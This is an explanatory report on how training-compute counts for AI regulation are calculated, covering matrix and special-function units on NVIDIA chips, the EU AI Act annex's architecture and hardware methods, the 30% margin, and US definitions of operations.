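# Compute thresholds and mixed hardware: how the choice of execution unit changes the operation count

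## Operations, thresholds and the parts of an AI chip

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by a law or regulation. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, its developer has extra duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, usually on floating-point numbers (which a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation) and sometimes on integers. During training, a computer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training the largest models takes well over 10^25 operations.

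FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week when running at 312 trillion operations per second.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. US export controls on chips instead use a rate, the maximum number of operations a chip could perform per second.

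Regulators count operations because they want to know which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them, and most direct measures of danger need a finished model. Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on a chain of correlations. More training compute goes with a lower loss (the model's error in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. A developer can estimate the count in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. The count is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, and it rises with the cost of training. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so small firms mostly stay below the threshold.

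None of these correlations is tight. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude" proxy and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They therefore recommend using the threshold as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and not to determine what safety measures a developer must take.

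A filter still needs a count that two people can agree on. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists, but argue that the details hardly matter while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% miscount equals about two months of growth. This argument is reasonable for following the trend, but less useful to a developer whose run ends close to the threshold, where 30% decides whether the duties apply. Part of the disagreement comes from the chip, which contains several kinds of arithmetic circuit. Engineers can divide the same computation among these circuits in different ways, which changes the operation count.

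### The units inside the chip

An execution unit is a circuit that carries out one class of instruction. LSU (2021), a set of university lecture notes, calls this a "functional unit". NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processors that work in parallel. Each has 128 general-purpose units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, and four matrix units, which it calls tensor cores (NVIDIA, 2022). A general-purpose unit does ordinary arithmetic one element at a time. It can add, multiply, or do a multiply-accumulate, which is one multiplication followed by one addition. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once. Special function units return an exponential, a logarithm or a reciprocal in a single instruction. Each processor has sixteen of these, four in each quarter, according to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*.

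A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, needs all of them. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, the chip compares tokens by multiplying two matrices, Q and K, which gives a table of scores S. A function called softmax turns each row of S into positive weights that add up to one. The chip then multiplies this table of weights, P, by a matrix V, which mixes information between tokens according to the weights. The feed-forward part multiplies each token's list by other large matrices.

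All of these products run on the matrix units. The special function units compute the exponentials inside softmax. The general-purpose units find the largest score in each row, hide scores that a token may not use, and do the rescaling and addition.

The rates below are per clock cycle and per processor. The matrix rates are for 16-bit numbers and come from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program for computing attention on NVIDIA's chips. The general-purpose rate is for 32-bit numbers and comes from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*. Both sources give the same rate for exponentials. The B200 is the H100's successor and has 148 processors.

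| Unit | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 4,096 operations | 8,192 operations |
| General-purpose units | 128 multiply-accumulates (256 operations) | 128 multiply-accumulates (256 operations) |
| Special function units | 16 exponentials | 16 exponentials |

The matrix rate doubled between the two chips, but the exponential rate did not change. Zadouri and colleagues work out the consequence for a block of attention in which 128 tokens attend to 128 others, with 128 numbers per token. The two matrix products take 8.4 million operations, and softmax needs 16,384 exponentials. On one B200 processor, the matrix products and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles, although there are 512 matrix operations for every exponential. An engineer who wants a faster program therefore has good reason to move some exponentials to another unit, which changes the number of operations without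 changing the model.

The balance between matrix and exponential rates changes with each generation, so a division of work that is efficient on one chip may not be on the next. Zadouri and colleagues give 32 exponentials per clock for the B300, a later version of the B200. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) cites NVIDIA figures showing that the next design, Rubin, has twice the matrix rate per clock of Blackwell (the B200's generation), while its exponential rate is twice as high for 32-bit numbers and four times as high for 16-bit ones.

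Other makers divide the work similarly. Google's TPU has a matrix multiply unit, a vector unit, a scalar unit and a unit that rearranges data, as Norrie and Patil (2020) show in slides on the chip's design. The vector unit handles element-by-element arithmetic, so it corresponds roughly to NVIDIA's general-purpose units. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives the matrix unit's peak in one version, the TPU v5e, as 1.97 × 10^14 FLOP/s and notes that the vector unit has a different peak. The names can mislead, because another chapter, *How to Think About TPUs*, uses "TensorCore" for the whole core, including the vector unit, whereas NVIDIA's tensor core is only the matrix unit.

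### Counting a matrix multiplication

Multiplying a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns by one with 3 rows and 2 columns gives a matrix with four entries. If the first row is (1, 2, 3) and the first column is (4, 5, 6), the first entry is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32. By hand, this takes three multiplications and two additions. A machine does it as three multiply-accumulates that start from zero, so the convention is to count three multiplications and three additions. At six operations per entry, the four entries take 24 operations.

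In general, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk operations. The strict count for the small example is 20 instead of 24, but the relative difference shrinks as k grows. When k is 16,384, a typical width for a large model, it is one part in 32,768. The factor of two matters more, because some researchers report multiply-accumulates instead of operations. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, notes that one multiply-accumulate is worth about 2 FLOP, so confusing the two units makes a count wrong by about a factor of two.

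The usual estimate of training compute follows from 2mnk. When one token passes through a weight matrix of k rows and n columns, m is 1, so the product takes 2kn operations. The matrix holds kn parameters, which makes two operations per parameter. For a whole model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N operations per token.

Training then runs backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. At every weight matrix, the backward pass needs two products of the same size as the forward one. The first gives the change in the parameters, and the second gives the error signal for the previous layer. Together they take 4N operations per token, which brings the total to 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

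*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses 6ND as the standard approximation. For a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N counts only the active ones. The paper's list includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 4 × 10^25, well over it. The lower figure is correct because the chips never do the multiplications for parameters that a token doesn't pass through.

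The 6ND formula counts only products that involve parameters. It leaves out the two attention products, QK and PV, because they multiply tokens by tokens and contain no parameters. It also leaves out softmax, normalisation and the step that updates the parameters.

### Counting a softmax

Softmax has no standard formula for its operation count, as matrix multiplication does with 2mnk. For a row of four scores, a program finds the largest (three comparisons), subtracts it from each score (four subtractions), takes four exponentials, adds them up (three additions) and divides each by the sum (four divisions). That makes 18 steps, or 15 if comparisons don't count as arithmetic. Replacing the four divisions with one reciprocal and four multiplications adds one step.

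The operation count varies more for the exponential than in these cases. A special function unit computes a power of two in one instruction, which is arguably one operation. A power of e needs a multiplication first, which a programmer can often merge with an earlier rescaling, so the count is one or two. A program that builds the exponential out of ordinary multiplications and additions needs several operations. The same source code can also give different counts over time as the compiler, the software that translates it into machine instructions, changes. According to NVIDIA's guide, the number of native instructions for functions the hardware does not support directly "may fluctuate with every compiler version".

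People who need an operation count for a function such as softmax choose a figure themselves. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, counts the operations in Meta's Llama 3 language models. It uses a fixed factor of 2 for every matrix product, but for softmax it leaves the number of operations per element as a named constant for the modeller to fill in.

### Three meanings of "compute used"

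Even when only matrix products are counted, "the compute used to train a model" can refer to three quantities. Model FLOP are the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Hardware FLOP are the operations that the machine executes, including any it repeats. Peak rate times time is the number of operations that the chips could have executed, at the rate on their data sheet, in the hours that the developer occupied them.

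Training the attention block from above requires six matrix products, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, each taking 4.2 million operations. To save memory, however, the program recomputes the table of scores S in the backward pass instead of storing it, as the same team explains in its blog post on *FlashAttention-4*. This adds a fifth product to the backward pass and brings the total executed to seven. Suppose this takes one B200 processor 5,120 clock cycles. At its peak of 8,192 operations per cycle, the processor could have done ten products in that time.

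The model FLOP are then 25 million, the hardware FLOP are 29 million, and the peak rate multiplied by the time gives 42 million. Utilisation, the share of the peak rate achieved, is 60% using model FLOP and 70% using hardware FLOP. A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which operations were counted and which peak rate was used. The H100 has many peak rates. For one 16-bit format, NVIDIA's preliminary figures were 120 trillion FLOP/s on the general-purpose units and 1,000 trillion on the matrix units.

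*Please Report Your Compute* recommends two ways of estimating training compute. The first calculates model FLOP from the model's architecture. The second estimates operations from peak rate, training time and a guess at utilisation. The article considers the first generally more accurate and the second often easier. Hardware FLOP should in principle come from profilers, programs that record what a chip does as it runs, but the article reports that profilers sometimes overcount and sometimes undercount.

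### The reference run

The training of Llama 3.1 405B shows how large these differences are in practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, documents that run in unusual detail. In the table below, an attention head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel, each on its own slice of the numbers that represent a token.

| Feature | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
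| Parameters | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| Layers | 126 |
| Numbers per token | 16,384 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128, each of size 128 |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens for most of the run, rising to 131,072 |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Achieved rate per chip | 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s |
| Utilisation (model FLOP, 16-bit peak) | 38 to 43% |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

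*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* appears to give the plain 6ND figure for model FLOP, without the attention products, since 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10^25. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), a set of instructions for measuring chips on this model, includes the attention products in its count of model FLOP. It gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than 6ND. One percentage point of that excess looks like a mistake, because NVIDIA's formula has 16 groups of a certain attention matrix where Meta's report has 8. With 8 groups, the excess is 8%.

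The gap widens with sequence length, because each token attends to more others. At 131,072 tokens, the attention products take sixteen times as many operations per token as at 8,192, more than all the products with parameters combined. Meta used long sequences for only about 800 billion tokens and lengthened them in stages. If all those tokens had come in full-length sequences, their attention products would have added about 7% to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

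Hardware FLOP should be close to model FLOP for most of this run, because Meta trained on the 8,192-token sequences without activation checkpointing. With this common memory-saving technique, chips discard intermediate results and recompute them later.

Multiplying the chip's peak rate by the training time gives a much higher count. According to Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, training the 405B model took 30.84 million H100-hours. NVIDIA's final figure for the chip's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s. The product is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is nearly three times the reported figure and just above the American threshold, whereas the reported figure is well below it. Meta reports that over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If a tenth of the hours were lost and utilisation was 40%, the count falls to 4.0 × 10^25, which is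 consistent with the reported figure.

The reference run's reported count is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so one per cent of it is 3.8 × 10^23. The reported count is 3.8 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 to reach 10^26.

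## The EU AI Act's threshold and its two counting methods

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If the cumulative computation used to train such a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, regulators presume that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption classifies the model as having systemic risk. Its provider, the company that places it on the European market under its own name, must then evaluate it, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

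The Act sets the compute threshold but doesn't explain how to count operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) gives two counting methods. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

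There is no good evidence that the Commission has revised the annex. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the July 2025 text. A law firm's update, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip for 2025. A regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, but it does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for a technical standard for general-purpose models. The annex therefore remains the closest thing to an official European counting method.

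The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative operation count before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. If a provider above the threshold argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the count exceeds 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

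The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably is if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Office (2025), the Commission's department for AI, had proposed 10^22 in a consultation draft that April. The Commission raised the figure because it considered several of the draft's examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, unrepresentative. The 10^23 threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

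### What the annex includes

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of training data that the provider keeps private. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

The annex also asks providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision". Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, and so does multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although the second takes far more circuitry. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, gives the reason for this rule. A model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only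 marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit numbers, so a count meant to indicate capability can ignore the number of bits. The study makes an exception for BitNet, a design with one-bit parameters, and scales its count down based on energy use.

### Counting from the architecture

The architecture method multiplies the number of combined forward and backward passes through the model by the number of operations in each combined pass. For "some dense large language models", the European Commission allows a shortcut, C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is the 6ND formula with P in place of N.

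"Dense" means that every token passes through all the parameters. The AI Office's April draft defined P as the parameters active in a forward pass, so the formula also worked for mixture-of-experts models. The final text defines P as the total number of parameters and restricts the formula to dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, a provider must use the general rule and count the operations in a pass, which again comes to about six per active parameter per token. A provider who overlooked the word "dense" and applied the formula to Trinity Large would overstate the operation count by a factor of about 30.

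In a footnote, the European Commission also defines "large", and the definition looks wrong. It treats a model as large if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length, the number of tokens it processes at once. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and every language model has more parameters than that. Yet at this length the attention products, which 6PD leaves out, are substantial.

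The factor of 1/12 makes sense if the footnote meant the model's width d, which is the length of the vector that represents each token. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, so its products with parameters take about 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. In a context of n tokens, each token attends to the tokens before it, on average about n/2 of them, so the two attention products take about 2dn operations per token. The ratio of 2dn to 24d² is n/(12d), so the attention products are negligible when the width, rather than the number of parameters, is much larger than n/12.

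The reference run has a width of 16,384. With 8,192 tokens, n/12 is 683 and the attention products add about 4%. With 131,072 tokens, they add two thirds. Both figures double if one also counts the scores that tokens may not use, as NVIDIA does in its 8% figure for the shorter length. Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate for the whole run, 3.8 × 10^25, with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. They consider the difference of about 6% small enough to recommend the simple formula for most models. That is reasonable for this run because Meta used long sequences for only about 5% of the tokens. It would not be reasonable for a model trained mainly on long documents, and Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas for training mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

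### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method starts from the chips. In the annex, the European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips (no longer the number of parameters), L the duration of use in seconds, H the chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, and U the average "GPU utilisation" over that time. GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for chips such as the H100.

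One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 1.08 × 10^23, which the annex rounds to 10^23. In the April draft, the AI Office assumed 56% for the same model and got 1.2 × 10^23. Both utilisation figures were assumed rather than measured, and at 46% the count would fall below the 10^23 threshold.

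A blanket 50% utilisation is also inaccurate for the reference run. At the peak rate, its chip-hours come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so 50% gives 5.5 × 10^25, about 45% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 Meta reported. Meta's own utilisation of 38 to 43% gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is still too high. Meta measured that range while training was under way, whereas the hours include time lost to failures and restarts. Matching the reported count would require an average of about 35% over all the hours. The annex specifies the average over the whole duration of use, but a developer could easily miss this when copying a figure from a technical report.

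### What utilisation means

The annex doesn't define utilisation, and the term has at least three meanings. They give different counts for the same work.

Suppose first that U is model FLOP utilisation, which is the model FLOP, M, divided by what all the chips could have done at their peak rate, N × L × H. The formula then becomes

C = N × L × H × M / (N × L × H) = M

Erben and colleagues use this meaning of U and report typical values of 20 to 60%. To find U, a developer measures how many tokens per second the chips process, multiplies by the operations per token, and divides by the peak rate. The operations per token come from the architecture, usually as six times the number of parameters. When the developer puts U into the hardware method, the chips, the time and the peak rate all cancel, leaving the same model count that the architecture method gives.

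This also explains why the two methods can agree so well. In the April draft, the AI Office worked out one example both ways. Training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes 1.98 × 10^22 operations according to 6PD. The training run took about 35,000 A100-hours at 56% utilisation, which gives 2.1 × 10^22. The draft presents the second figure as confirmation of the first. However, the 56% came from the model's documentation, whose writers probably calculated it from model FLOP. If so, the agreement shows that they divided correctly and recorded the hours accurately, but it isn't independent evidence of how many operations the chips carried out.

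U could also be the rate at which the chips executed all operations, divided by their peak rate. The formula then gives hardware FLOP, which include repeated operations. Since the annex excludes recomputation, a developer would have to estimate these and subtract them.

In its third meaning, U is the share of time the chip was busy. Common monitoring tools show a figure like this as "GPU utilisation". Using it for U makes the operation count too high, because a busy chip rarely works at its peak rate. It waits for data from memory or runs steps that can't use the matrix units.

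For the attention block from the previous section, the first meaning gives 25 million operations, the second gives 29 million, and the third gives 42 million if the processor was busy throughout. The third meaning would inflate the count more for the reference run. Meta counts about 90% of that run's elapsed time as useful training, and a developer who used that figure as U would get 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 2.6 times the reported count.

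The meaning chosen for U also determines how the formula counts work outside the matrix units. Erben and colleagues write that element-by-element operations, such as additions and normalisation, are a very small part of the total, and that a hardware-based estimate includes them by default. But the estimate doesn't include them if U is model FLOP utilisation, which the study uses elsewhere. A developer who calculates U from 6ND has left these operations out, and multiplying by chip-hours doesn't add them back. If U is busy time, the formula includes them at too high a rate. Every second that an H100 spends on general-purpose work alone would count as a second of matrix work, which overstates the operations by a factor of 16, or 32 on a B200.

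### Which peak rate to use

If a developer trains on several types of chip, the annex defines H as the average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. With 10,000 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s and 10,000 A100s at 312 trillion, H would be 650.5 trillion. The resulting total is exact only if both types run at the same utilisation. If the H100s achieve 40% and the A100s 50%, a developer who uses the average of 45% for both will overstate the total by 6%.

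The annex has no corresponding rule for the different units inside one chip. Its phrase "GPUs or other hardware units" refers to whole chips. The European Commission's H100 example uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the rate of the matrix units with 16-bit numbers, without explaining why the other units are excluded. Adding the general-purpose units would raise H by about 6%. This omission matters little as long as the developer measures U against the same peak, since H then cancels.

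If the two don't match, H no longer cancels. Suppose a developer trains a model for 4.2 million hours on H100s and measures a utilisation of 40% against the 16-bit peak. The count is 6.0 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The H100's 8-bit peak is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, twice as high. If the developer uses this figure as H but keeps the 40%, the count becomes 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. The true count is 50% below the reported one, well outside the annex's 30% margin. The run's utilisation against the 8-bit peak is 20%, which gives a count of 6.0 × 10^24 again.

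The reverse mistake should worry a regulator more. If the developer measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak but uses the 16-bit peak as H, the count halves. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations would then appear as 8 × 10^24, and the developer would not notify the Commission.

In its April draft, the AI Office partly addressed this problem by asking for a weighted average of H when a developer used the same type of chip with different number formats. It didn't specify the weights, which affect the result. Suppose a run does 70% of its operations with 8-bit numbers and 30% with 16-bit ones. Weighting the two peaks by operations gives about 1,680 trillion FLOP/s. But the 16-bit operations take longer, and weighting by the time each format would need at its peak gives about 1,520 trillion. The second figure is correct because the formula multiplies H by time. The Commission dropped number formats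 from the final text, so a provider who mixes them now has no instruction on H.

When a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while running another with 8-bit numbers, monitoring tools can't divide the chip's utilisation between the two jobs. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format and accept that this may overstate the total. If nearly all the work is in 16-bit numbers and the developer hasn't restated U against the higher peak, the overstatement approaches a factor of two. They call this approach a conservative baseline, which is fair from the regulator's point of view, but it produces the same error as using the wrong line of the data sheet.

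### The 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete, and it expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. Under the April draft, which had no overall margin, the AI Office accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. That limit applied to shortcuts in the arithmetic, whereas the 30% margin covers all sources of error together. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists the specified margin among the notable changes.

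The margin is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, so the range of permitted reports is asymmetric around the true count. If a provider reports E, the true count may lie anywhere from 0.7E to 1.3E. A provider whose true count is T may therefore report anything from T/1.3 to T/0.7, which is between 23% too little and 43% too much. Two providers with identical runs could report figures that differ by a factor of 1.86 and both comply, which makes the requirement to report two significant digits seem a little odd.

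The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so the margin matters for runs near the threshold. A run of up to 1.3 × 10^25 operations could honestly be estimated at or below 10^25, and a run of just over 7 × 10^24 could be estimated above it. The reference run is far above this range, and its permissible reports, from 2.9 to 5.4 × 10^25, all exceed the threshold.

The annex also doesn't clearly define the true value from which the margin of error is measured. It describes the architecture method as estimating "the number of operations performed", which suggests hardware FLOP. But it excludes recomputation, which chips do perform, and this points to model FLOP. Its shortcut, 6PD, counts only the products with parameters. The most natural reading is that the true value is model FLOP and the 30% margin covers everything else. If that is right, exponentials and other work outside the matrix units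 hardly matter for compliance, provided they stay a small part of the total. However, the Commission doesn't say this, and a provider who counted every executed operation except recomputation could also claim to be following the text.

### How far the two methods differ

Erben and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train notable models, to compare the two methods on models whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. They found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 (±0.68) across 23 pairs of estimates, and they consider the estimates comparable. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when its researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

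A factor of 1.4 is acceptable for tracking a trend over many orders of magnitude, but it is as large as the Commission's whole margin. If a provider reports the higher of two such estimates, the lower one is 29% below it, just inside the margin, but if the provider reports the lower, the higher one is 40% above it, outside the margin. The comparison can't show which method was more accurate, since nobody has an independent count for these models.

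The study nevertheless favors the hardware method for regulation because the method is simple, works with any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's architecture or dataset size. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These advantages are practical and unrelated to accuracy. *Please Report Your Compute*, which shares an author with the study, had described the architecture method as generally more accurate.

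The advantage for verification is also limited, because an outsider can check N, L and H but has to rely on the developer for U. The study gives 20% to 60% as the typical range for U, so the same chips and hours can give counts that differ by up to a factor of three. To check a claimed model FLOP utilisation, a regulator needs to know the operations per token, and therefore something about the architecture. The study partly addresses this by recommending that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them would prompt questions. But comparing the two is a useful check only if the developer didn't derive the utilisation from the architecture count.

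For the final figure, Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the architecture method gives 8 × 10^24 and the hardware method 1.12 × 10^25, a factor of 1.4 apart. Their harmonic mean is

2 × 8 × 11.2 / (8 + 11.2) × 10^24 = 9.3 × 10^24

The model stays below the threshold, although one of the estimates is above it. The ordinary average, 9.6 × 10^24, is also below the threshold, but the harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate. In this example, the harmonic mean would reach 10^25 only if the hardware estimate rose to 1.33 × 10^25, whereas the ordinary average would reach it at 1.2 × 10^25. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower estimate, so a developer with one estimate below 5 × 10^24 would remain under the threshold however high the other was.

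The only reason given in the study for this choice is that it makes the measurement more robust. It protects against one estimate being far too high, such as a utilisation figure based on busy time, but offers little protection against one being too low, which a regulator has more reason to fear. The Commission did not adopt the suggestion, and its annex lets providers choose either method.

Erben and colleagues also warn that neither method gives the correct amount of compute. They say that the configuration of drivers (the software that controls the chip), compiler optimisations and the chip's instruction set can all affect the final count, and they mention a margin of error as one way to deal with this. These factors affect hardware FLOP but not 6PD, which gives the same result for every driver and chip. The warning therefore applies mainly to developers who measure the count on the machine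 rather than calculate it from the model's mathematics.

### The industry's earlier principles

Much of the annex has a precedent in the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The brief sets out seven principles for measuring training compute.

| Frontier Model Forum | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Count all operations equally, whatever the precision | Same rule |
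| Choose between architecture and hardware methods according to context | Same choice, with utilisation added to the hardware method |
| Leave out recomputation | Same rule |
| Leave out discarded versions and branches | Similar rule for failed experiments and exploratory research |
| Add up the compute of separately trained models only if further joint training combines them | Add up the compute whenever a provider merges the models' parameters |
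| Accept approximations that change the total by less than 5% | In the April draft only; the final text has the 30% margin |
| Report only the best variant of a model in a fixed period, such as six months | No such rule; a provider's later versions count as the same model |

The Commission thus adopted equal counting, the choice of methods and the exclusion of recomputation almost unchanged. Developers and regulators understandably agree on excluding recomputation, since it adds nothing to a model's abilities and counting it would penalise developers who are short of memory.

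The Commission's hardware method improves on the Frontier Model Forum version it was modelled on, which multiplies total chip-days by the chip's peak rate and makes no allowance for utilisation. Omitting utilisation nearly triples the count for the reference run. The Forum treats the hardware method as a rough first check and regards the architecture method as more precise and often preferable, whereas the Joint Research Centre study prefers the hardware method.

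The Forum's wording is clearer about integer operations. Its rule of equal counting covers "any numerical operation", and it mentions that developers train models with either floating-point or integer operations. Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations, and the annex's rule that all operations count equally doesn't mention integers. A developer who trained a model partly with 8-bit integers would have to decide alone whether to include those multiplications in the European count.

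## How US rules define a training operation

US rules have mostly avoided Europe's uncertainty about whether integer operations count by naming both kinds of arithmetic. Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions further, but President Trump revoked it before any final definition appeared.

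California's legislature kept the phrase in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law does not specify how to count the operations within each stage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of the new state laws. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and integer operations still count.

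The AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation of January 2025, has a different wording and much more detail.

| Text | Words that define the quantity | Do integers count? | Instructions for counting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "integer or floating-point operations" | Yes | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | "mathematical operations" | Yes, by implication | Technical notes with a worked example | Rescinded in November 2026 |
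| California's SB 53 | "integer or floating-point operations" | Yes | Stages of training only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | "integer or floating-point operations" | Yes | None for single operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### What the state laws leave undefined

California's law sets its threshold as a "quantity of computing power" but does not specify whether that means model FLOP, hardware FLOP or peak rate multiplied by time. Only peak rate multiplied by time would put the reference run above the threshold. The argument for counting idle capacity in this way is weak, because the threshold is a number of operations and a chip performs none while it waits for data. The wording gives the method a little support, since "computing power" can mean the capacity of a machine.

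The text is less clear on whether to count model FLOP or hardware FLOP. A developer who recomputes intermediate results does use the extra operations to train the model. The European annex explicitly excludes these operations, but the Californian definition doesn't mention them.

Including integer operations also creates a small problem, because programs use integers for more than the model's mathematics. For example, they use them to calculate memory addresses and count how many times a loop has run. Taken literally, the term "integer operations" includes this bookkeeping, and the amount of it depends on how an engineer wrote the program and which compiler translated it.

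The effect has an upper limit. If all 128 general-purpose units on one H100 processor did an integer addition on every clock cycle, while the matrix units ran at 40% of their peak of 4,096 operations per cycle, the additions would raise the count by about 8%. Real programs probably stay well below this, and a regulator seems unlikely to ask for the figure. Still, a developer with a count of 9.5 × 10^25 would want to know whether bookkeeping operations count, and neither state's definition specifies this.

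### The technical note to entry 4E091

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, gives the most detailed American instructions for counting operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued it. The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled goods and technologies, covering the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company needed a licence to send such parameters to any other country, unless an exception applied or it had published them.

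In a technical note to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined operations as "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training". Pre-training is the main training run. The definition does not specify a number format, so it includes integer operations. It excludes the collection and curation of training data. Exporters had to count the operations required for every step of training, forward and backward, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

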